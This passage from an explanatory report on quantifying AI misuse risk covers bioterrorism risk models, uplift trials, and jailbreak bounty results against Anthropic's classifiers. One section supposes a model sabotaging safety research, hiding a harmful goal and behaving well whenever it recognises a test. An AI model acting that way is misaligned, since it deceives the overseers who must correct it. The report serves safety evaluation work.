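Experts who know a new model well might produce a better estimate by judging the total harm directly. They can consider effects that a chain leaves out. If cyberattacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence. The SaferAI models treat the number of attackers and the damage per attack as separate factors, and they hold defences constant. Two benchmark scores also describe only a small part of what a model can do. Experts may agree on every small question and still reject the total, because the analyst chose which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

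However, an overall number doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Suppose two experts both put the yearly risk at 1 percent. One expects a hundred clumsy attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the other expects a single attempt by a skilled group with a 1 in 100 chance. The first might want the developer to ban suspicious accounts, while the second might want better protection against expert jailbreaks. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing each number behind the total lets experts find out exactly where they disagree and correct the estimates together.

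*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies both methods to one scenario, an epidemic that a person or small group causes deliberately. Its model divides the population into three groups. The table gives Righetti's rounded estimates for today and for a future in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning. The last row is the product of these estimates and a 20 percent chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

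| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20 percent, rising to 40 | 1 percent, rising to 11 | 0.1 percent, rising to 1 |
| Would not be caught or stopped | 67 percent | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million, rising to 0.06 | 0.01 per million, rising to 0.02 |
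| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12 percent, rising to 0.24 | 0.03 percent, rising to 0.69 | 0.01 percent, rising to 0.21 |

The total rises from about 0.16 percent to 1.1 percent. Righetti, who simulated the full ranges, reports an increase from 0.15 percent to 1.05.

Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk today, but with the AI coach, graduates without that training account for about 60 percent. A single overall estimate could not have shown this shift, which would give a developer more reason to focus on preventing its model from teaching beginners.

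The table also shows how much the estimated risk depends on people's willingness to attack. Righetti assumed that people without a biology PhD would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI could help them, an assumption no laboratory trial could test. Without it, the estimated risk with AI would be about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They estimated each factor, saw the total their figures implied, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that total. Several reviewers' overall estimates did differ, but the group medians stayed close to the model's. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1 percent without the AI coach to 0.6 percent with it.

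This agreement is weaker evidence for the chain than it appears, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and had just seen their own totals, so their overall estimates weren't independent of either. A better test would be to ask one group of experts only for the total and another only for the factors.

The reviewers' uncertainty grew along the chain of estimates, as expected from the arithmetic. The high end of their typical range was about 10 times the low end for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 times for the risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 times for the expected deaths.

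A developer can use both methods. If the chain gives 1 in 100 and the experts' overall estimate is 1 in 10, the developer should ask the experts what the chain left out, and plan for the higher figure until it has an answer.

### Harm from a model's own conduct

The chains above all start with people who want to cause harm. A model could also cause harm itself, for example by sabotaging the safety research that its developer asks it to do. Analysts have no record of catastrophes caused this way, so they cannot estimate a frequency from past cases. Smaller incidents can show how a model misbehaves, but not how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

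An analyst can still write the risk as a chain of probabilities, such as the chance that training has given the model an undetected harmful goal, that the model gets an opportunity to act on it, that monitoring fails, and that severe harm follows. But the first probability is a degree of belief about one particular model, not a rate that anyone can observe. Testing provides limited evidence about it, because a model with a harmful goal might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

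Multiplying by the number of actors doesn't work for copies of a model either. They have the same training, so if one has a harmful goal, the others almost certainly have it too. Twenty unrelated terrorist groups that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of success create a total risk of about 1 in 100, but a 1 in 2,000 chance that a model has a harmful goal stays the same however many copies are running. If the model does have the goal, every copy may act on it.

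Once a model could automate enough AI research, Anthropic's policy in February 2026 required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. That month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to a threshold that had become hard to apply, although the reports would still require subjective judgement.

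The main conclusions in such assessments are usually in words, such as the "very unlikely" in Anthropic's August risk report. A word like "low" doesn't specify a probability or a time period, and it's often unclear whether the risk is low in absolute terms or only compared with that of other models. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 100 a year and another 1 in 100,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, as in the invented case, the first reader would conclude that the developer must reduce the risk by a factor of 100, and the second that no reduction is needed.

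Describing risk in words also makes it hard to follow changes from one model to the next. If a company called one model's risk "very low" and its successor's "low", readers would learn that the company thought the risk had risen, but not whether by half or fiftyfold. If it called both "very low", the risk could still have risen several times over.

A company could fix this by publishing what its words mean. It might define "very low" as less than 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The estimates would be just as subjective, but outsiders could compare them with a limit and see when they changed. If the company could only place the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, it could publish that range, and readers would know it had not yet shown the risk to be below 1 in 10,000.

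## Measuring how much a model adds to a threat

The factor in a risk model that a developer can test most directly is how much its AI improves a person's chance of completing a step. In the previous section's example, the unguarded model raised a group's chance of making a working weapon from 5 to 25 percent. To check such a figure, the developer has to know how often the people who used the model would have succeeded without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the same person can't both use the model and not use it.

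Comparing people who chose to use a model with people who didn't is unreliable. Suppose 30 percent of the students who used a chatbot finished a difficult experiment, and 15 percent of the others did. The chatbot may have doubled their chances, or the keenest students may have been the most likely to try it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the chatbot at random. Every kind of student, keen or not, is then equally likely to end up in either group, including kinds the researchers didn't think to measure.

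### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial applies this method to dangerous skills. The researchers:

1. recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as people with no laboratory experience;
2. choose a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one;
3. publish in advance what will count as success and how they will analyse the results;
4. assign people at random to use the model or to join a control group, which usually has only the internet;
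5. have assessors grade the work without knowing who used the model;
6. divide the success rate with the model by the success rate without it.

A result of 2 means that the model doubled the success rate.

Fixing the analysis in advance matters because researchers with many results can nearly always find an impressive one. If they test five independent skills and the model affects none of them, there is still about a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one result will look significant at the usual 5 percent level.

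### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

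The study had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers told participants the goals but not the methods, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

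Hong and colleagues registered this outcome before the trial and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. After the trial, they lowered the standard for producing the virus because they had given participants too little DNA to meet the original one. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group.

Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The chatbots could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half, so the trial is weak evidence that they made no difference.

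Other results favoured the chatbots. In the group that had them, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots would make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves more caution than the planned one, but it uses far more data.

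The factor of 1.42 applies to one task, and an attacker has to complete several. If a chatbot raised the success rate at each of three independent steps by that factor, success at all three would become 1.42³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely. But the same statistical model estimates a factor of only 1.32 for the core sequence the novices attempted, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, who co-led the research, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the chatbots would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

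### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference nine times in ten. But success was much rarer than they expected, and rare outcomes require larger groups. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is

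n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a doubling from 6 to 12 percent, n is about 353.

| Success rate | Multiple | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8.4 percent | 1.4 | 1,815 |
| 6 to 12 percent | 2 | 353 |
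| 6 to 16.8 percent | 2.8 | 132 |
| 6 to 30 percent | 5 | 37 |

A trial with about 76 people in each group can therefore reliably detect a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, even using a test only for improvement.

With an easier task, detecting a doubling in the success rate from 30 to 60 percent takes only about 40 people in each group, but success at an easy task is weaker evidence that someone could do the difficult ones that stop most attackers. Researchers can also correct for chance differences between the groups, such as one having more people with laboratory experience, though this adds little precision to a trial in which only nine people succeeded. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) explains how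 such adjustments make an estimate more precise.

### Anthropic's multiples of 2.8 and 5

Few developers run uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. Participants in Anthropic's trials had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of Claude whose safeguards the company had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

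Anthropic set two limits in its early 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reported its tests of the model. An uplift of 5 or more in a "real-world" trial would mean significant additional risk, and 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic repeated both numbers in the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model and participants | Average score without it | Average score with it | Uplift |
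|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24 percent | 50 percent | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27 percent | 57 percent | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25 percent | 42 percent | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25 percent | 63 percent | 2.5 |

In both cards, Anthropic attributes the limits to a "threat analysis" and gives no derivation. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explains that it withholds details of the threats it prioritises to avoid encouraging misuse. Outsiders can still work out what kind of assumptions would produce such limits. If a model changes only an attacker's chance of success, then

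added risk = R × (u − 1),

where R is the yearly risk without the model and u is the uplift. The highest tolerable uplift is therefore 1 + T/R, where T is the tolerated addition. With T at 1 in 10,000, as in the invented case:

| Yearly risk without the model | Highest tolerable uplift |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 18,000 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

The limit depends almost entirely on how likely an attack already is and how much extra risk the company will accept, and an uplift trial measures neither. In the previous section's example, the risk without the model was 1 in 1,000, so an uplift of 2.8 would add 18 times as much risk as the company would accept. The calculation assumes that the number of attackers stays the same. If a model doubled that number, an uplift of 2.8 would multiply the risk by 5.6.

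The limits are also based on the assumption that the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the quality of the plan. A plan that scores 63 percent doesn't have a 63 percent chance of success. Every participant in the Claude Opus 4 trial made errors Anthropic classed as critical failures, so the real chance may have been close to zero in both groups. Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy than a real-world trial, and says it kept similar limits to be conservative.

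This makes the 2.8 cautious, but not the 5, which was out of reach. With a control group averaging 25 percent, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative for Claude Opus 4 was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach. If it means an average score of 80 percent, the level the company had registered in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it corresponds to an uplift of 3.2.

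Measured uplift also depends on the grading rubric. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. A change of that size could move a model across a limit.

The groups were also small, with 8 to 10 people each. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around both averages for Claude Opus 4. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the uplift of 2.5 has a 95 percent interval from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out significant help to novices and released the model with stronger safeguards. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, although the model would have passed under a strict reading of the limit.

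The laboratory trial seems more reassuring, because even the top of its interval for the core sequence, 2.35, is below 2.8. But Hong and colleagues tested only laboratory skills, and an attacker also needs to plan. If the gains in planning and laboratory work were independent, and plan scores represented chances of success, the combined uplift would be 2.5 × 1.32 = 3.3, which neither trial rules out.

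### Trial participants and real attackers

Most of the participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had at most 156 hours, could not study the techniques outside the sessions, and could not ask anyone for help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the attacker in Anthropic's framework as having funding and up to a year. With that much time, both groups would probably have done better, but nobody knows whether the ratio between them would have grown or shrunk.

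In other respects, the participants' work was easier. They received a working laboratory and didn't have to buy suspicious materials or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

People with more training may gain more from a chatbot because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. In a Scale AI study described by Hindustan Times, novices with chatbots scored 28 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, while the latest chatbots scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. Novices therefore got much less from the chatbots than they could have, and a more skilled attacker might close some of that gap. This is a reason to run separate trials with trained biologists.

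Averages can also hide the highest scorers, who matter most because an attack needs only one success. One Anthropic employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent when the group's average was 57 percent. Anthropic said even the best plan contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail, but developers should still report the best results as well as the average.

Trials measure a lack of expertise, which has stopped attackers before. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio said it was a major reason why past attempts to make biological weapons failed.

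### How quickly the results age

In 2023, researchers found no significant difference between attack plans written with chatbots and plans written with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the much higher scores with Claude Opus 4 as an update to that result. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people did basic tasks, and saw no uplift. Even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for it to help.

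Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, for only about the last two weeks. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Later trials have mostly tested work on a computer. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at Scale AI, and colleagues released one such trial in late February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reports that novices with chatbots in that trial were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. The review still relies on the mid-2025 trial for how much chatbots help novices in a laboratory. The difference between 4.16 and 1.42 could come from the models, the tasks or the participants, and only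 a new laboratory trial could separate these causes.

Anthropic has continued to run trials on written plans. One trial, with the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, concerned catastrophic weapons, a higher bar than the one for Claude Opus 4. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the company's results, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both greatly improved by the model and realistic to carry out.

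Anthropic's judgements about less demanding weapons have changed quickly. In May 2025, it concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 did not give novices significant help. According to its *Transparency Hub*, it released a later Sonnet model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with protections for a model that can help with known chemical and biological weapons. A risk estimate that still used the 2025 uplift of 1.7 would be badly out of date.

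Written tests are a faster alternative, but models soon reach the top scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most public multiple-choice tests in this field have saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish between models. A developer could instead repeat a short written trial with each new model and a laboratory trial every year or two, keeping the tasks and grading the same. Control groups without AI will become harder to find as AI spreads into ordinary search engines. Even in 2025, with AI tools blocked, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using them occasionally.

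### When a randomised trial is impossible

A developer may also want to know whether a safeguard has reduced misuse among its real customers. It can't recruit terrorists for a trial, and it may be unwilling to withhold the safeguard from a random half of its users. Evaluators have three main alternatives, all of which rely on records of how people use the model.

Suppose a developer turns on a biology filter for half of its customers, group A, on April 1, and for the rest, group B, on July 1. A separate monitor counts harmful answers per million conversations:

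| Quarter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| October to December | 50 | 50 |
| January to March | 45 | 45 |
| April to June | 20 | 36 |
| July to September | 18 | 16 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only group A, where the rate fell from 45 to 20, or by 56 percent. But the rate was already falling by 5 a quarter. If that trend had continued, the rate would have reached 40 without the filter, so the filter's effect is a 50 percent reduction, from 40 to 20.

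To estimate a trend, the developer needs many months of counts from an unchanged monitor, including months before the safeguard existed. Anything else that happens when the safeguard is introduced can bias the result, such as a new model or a news story that prompts curious questions. Anthropic introduced its biological weapons filters together with Claude Opus 4, so there is no earlier period when the public used that model without them. Adding a filter after an unusually bad month also biases the result, because the next month would probably have been better anyway.

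Staggered introduction allows a comparison with group B, which didn't yet have the filter. Group B's rate fell from 45 to 36 in the second quarter, perhaps because the developer had improved its refusal training for everyone. If group A's rate would also have fallen to 36 without the filter, then the filter reduced it from 36 to 20, or by 44 percent.

Measuring the filter's effect through a staggered rollout requires a record of which accounts had the filter on which dates. The result will be misleading if the developer starts with its riskiest customers, or if people whom the filter blocks open new accounts in a group that doesn't have it yet. Choosing the order at random would prevent the first problem and make the rollout a randomised trial. Staggering the rollout leaves some users without the filter for a while, which is easier to justify when the developer couldn't have introduced it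 everywhere at once.

A developer that turns on a filter for everyone on the same day can sometimes use a topic the filter doesn't cover for comparison. Anthropic's filters at first covered only biological weapons, so requests about chemical weapons could have indicated how misuse was changing without filters. The comparison would fail if people asking about chemical weapons were responding to different events than people asking about biological weapons.

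The third alternative is matching, in which the developer pairs each account that has the filter with a similar one that doesn't, using traits such as country, account age, amount of use and typical subjects. But accounts without the filter usually lack it for a reason. For example, Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after checking that they are legitimate. These organisations would probably ask more biology questions than other customers and have fewer bad intentions, so comparing them with the public could make the filter look useless or even harmful.

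Matching can only account for differences that the developer has recorded. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of school lessons on using chatbots, compared classes that the timetable had put in different groups. The groups had given similar answers about their earlier use of AI, but the study acknowledges that one group may simply have been better at science. For a developer, the corresponding unknown is intent, which matters far more and is much harder to record.

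All three methods also depend on the monitor detecting harmful answers that the filter missed. Anthropic checks conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate systems, but only where its privacy and data retention limits allow. If attackers prefer accounts whose data the company has agreed not to keep, or use a jailbreak that fools both the filter and the monitor, the company will overestimate the reduction.

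### Displacement and substitution

Even when a developer correctly measures a fall in misuse of one model, harm may not fall by the same amount. Displacement occurs when stopping an activity in one place moves it to another, as when burglars leave a guarded street for the next one. Substitution occurs when people replace what they have lost with something similar. An attacker refused by one chatbot may turn to a competing one, which would be both displacement and substitution.

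The effect on a claimed reduction is

net reduction = G × (1 − d × s),

where G is the reduction on the developer's own model, d is the share of blocked attackers who switch, and s is how likely they are to succeed with the alternative, relative to the original model. In the invented case, the unguarded model adds a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack and the safeguards remove 99 percent of it. If half of the blocked attackers switch to a rival model that is 80 percent as useful to them, the net reduction is

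0.99 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.594,

or 59 percent. The remaining risk is about 1 in 250, roughly 40 times the tolerated level. Better safeguards on the first model would hardly change this, because almost all of the remaining risk now comes from the rival.

The developer could reply that the rival's model isn't its responsibility. If the developer's model had never existed, the same attackers would have used the rival's, and the yearly risk would have been 0.4 percent. Against that baseline, the unguarded model added only 0.6 percentage points, and with safeguards it adds 0.006, or about 1 in 17,000, which meets the target. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. A developer would mislead the public if it ignored the rival's model when calculating the risk it had removed but counted that model when calculating the risk that remained.

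Developers' frameworks use different baselines to measure how much a model adds to a threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with those available in 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available. Of these baselines, only the current one includes today's rival chatbots.

An uplift trial can measure substitution directly if it has a third group that uses the best alternative model. If 6 percent succeed with the internet, 9 percent with the alternative and 12 percent with the new model, the new model doubles the success rate compared with the internet but raises it by only a third compared with the alternative. Hong and colleagues had no such group, and their participants could switch freely between three companies' chatbots, so their figure of 1.42 describes chatbots in general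 rather than any one company's product.

Displacement is harder to measure because the evidence is in another company's records. A developer can see that an account stopped asking about pathogens after a refusal, but not whether its owner gave up or went elsewhere. Developers could compare records to see whether harmful requests to the others rise after one strengthens its safeguards. This comparison would miss models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no record of how they are used.

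## Turning safeguard test results into a reduction in risk

The 99 percent reduction in the last example was an assumption. A developer that wants to support such a figure has to test its safeguards, and the tests produce other quantities:

- the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks;
- the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak;
- the share of misuse that monitoring detects;
- the time the company takes to respond.

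A company can measure block rates and expert hours by staging attacks on its own system. Detection is harder to measure because nobody knows how much real misuse the monitor missed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a plan to run the company's monitor on participants in its bug bounty, whom it already knows to be attacking. If the monitor flagged 45 of 50 participants who got past the filter, its detection rate would be 90 percent. The rate could be lower for real attackers, who might hide better than people who expect a reward.

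### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, Anthropic lists permitted and forbidden topics, has a language model write thousands of example conversations about each, and trains classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway.

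*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested the filters with machine-written jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, a factor of about 20. Running the model with the filters took 23.7 percent more computing power.

Sharma and colleagues also offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying (90 percent confidence interval 3,200 to 7,400). None got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold a product with it.

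One participant seemed to have succeeded. The filter had flagged the answers, but the surrounding software had kept sending text for a moment afterwards. A test of the filter alone would have missed this fault.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The four took an average of 50 hours, and none took less than 33.

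### Later filters and OpenAI's monitors

Further testing revealed weaknesses in the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if, for more than five of eight questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 |
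|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system that refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and increased total computation by about 1 percent. The system's first check reads the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity.

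The rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell by a factor of 3.7, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds, and a rate based on one discovery is very uncertain. The rate per attempt, one in 198,000, also makes the filter look harder to beat than it was. The person who found the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace of 114 an hour.

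Bounty participants may not be the strongest attackers either. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-filter system in the third row.

OpenAI has published response times for its newest monitors but no detection rate. These monitors watch for dangerous behaviour by OpenAI's own models during training and testing, not for misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that need little computing power, check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm,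 they should pause the activity.

A response could therefore take about an hour, but only when the monitors detect the behaviour. If they missed one dangerous episode in ten, responding faster would not reduce the risk from the missed episodes. Estimating how much the monitors reduce risk therefore requires knowing what share of dangerous episodes they miss.

### Why a block rate is not a risk reduction

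A filter that blocks 95 percent of harmful requests seems to reduce risk by a factor of 20. That is true only if each attacker tries once. If tries are independent, as in the earlier calculation for xAI's limit, the chance that at least one gets through rises quickly:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Reduction factor | Block rate needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 20 | 99 percent |
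| 5 | 23 percent | 4.4 | 99.8 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent | 1.1 | 99.98 percent |

The filter hardly protects against an attacker who has 50 tries and needs only one answer. If the company closes accounts after five tries, the factor rises to about 4, still far below the 100 that the invented case requires. Closing accounts helps only if attackers can't easily open new ones, because someone with ten accounts has 50 tries again.

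Most attackers would need more than one answer, which favours the developer. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a multi-step project. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six out of ten questions, so they assume a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40 percent chance of a partial one. If a partial answer always made the project fail, the chance of completing ten independent steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, which is 165 times lower than for someone who gets every answer. If partial answers were good enough half the time, the chance would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, which is about 9 times lower.

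A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because someone who has one can get help with every step. Anthropic therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks rather than the average block rate.

The block rate also depends on the requests in the test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic measured its filters on several sets:

| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to dangerous knowledge | 64.6 percent |
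| VCT, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments | 72.3 percent |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3 percent |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks | 99.7 percent |
| Requests from Anthropic's own uplift trial | 100 percent |

WMDP and VCT leave out the most dangerous questions for safety reasons. A good filter should let some of the remaining questions through, so the low figures at the top aren't necessarily failures. But a company that published only one of these figures could give almost any impression of its filter, depending on which one it chose.

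Even a suitable block rate must be compared with how often the same prompts succeed without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty against a model with no safeguards, and only about 16 percent produced a harmful answer, probably because participants had reworded many questions so heavily that they no longer asked for anything dangerous. With refusal training and both filters, 0.5 percent succeeded. The safeguards therefore reduced the success rate by a factor of about 32, rather than the factor of 200 you would get by assuming that every prompt succeeds without them.

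Finally, an answer that gets past a filter may be less useful than one from an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two types of jailbreak on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with the first and 32 percent with the second. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing with the first jailbreak and about 15 percent with the second. Attackers would look for jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

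### How layers combine

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. If two layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both, which would be enough for the invented case. But layers often have the same weaknesses. For example, two filters that Anthropic trained on the same conversations may both miss an attack that those conversations didn't cover.

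Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, so that whenever one layer fails in this way, the other does too. Shared failures then let through 1 percent of attacks, and each layer separately misses another 9 percent. The chance that an attack gets past both is about

0.01 + 0.09² = 0.018,

or a factor of 55. A third layer with the same weakness would raise the factor only to 93, whereas three independent layers would give 1,000. However many such layers the developer added, the factor could never exceed 100, because the shared 1 percent would get past them all.

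A developer therefore gains more from adding a different kind of layer than from adding another of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this in about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Scores from their check on the model's internal activity correlated less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores correlated with each other. Combining the internal check with one filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters.

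Testing all the safeguards together removes the need to assume how often they fail on the same attacks. On the bounty prompts that Sharma and colleagues replayed, 14 percent of attacks succeeded against refusal training alone. Adding a filter on requests cut this to 2 percent, and adding a filter on answers cut it to 0.5 percent. The first filter therefore reduced successful attacks by a factor of 7 and the second by a further factor of 4, for a combined factor of 28. The combined factor accounts for any failures the filters shared on those prompts, but an attacker who knows about both filters can look for a method that defeats both.

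Two filters in sequence do not always stop more attacks than one. In Anthropic's production version, the stronger filter examines only the roughly 5.5 percent of traffic that a simpler first check sends to it, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage clears it. If each stage independently missed one attack in ten, 19 percent would get through, compared with 10 percent for one stage alone. The arrangement saves computing power, and it works as long as the first check misses very little.

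### From expert hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn test results into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example involves a hypothetical company whose model could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

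1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered, and the company records how many each member has obtained after each hour.
3. The company adds time for account bans. It doesn't ban the red team, which would slow the test down, but tells members when it would have done so. A separate team measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account.
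4. An uplift model combines this extra time with estimates of how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed.
5. The company compares the resulting risk with a limit, T.

The uplift model calculates expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the harm from each success, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many attackers invest that much time. The risk that the guarded model adds is R with it minus R without it. Safeguards change p(t) because attackers reach the same chance of success later. If someone would need 100 days with an unguarded model and the safeguards cost another 100, that person needs 200.

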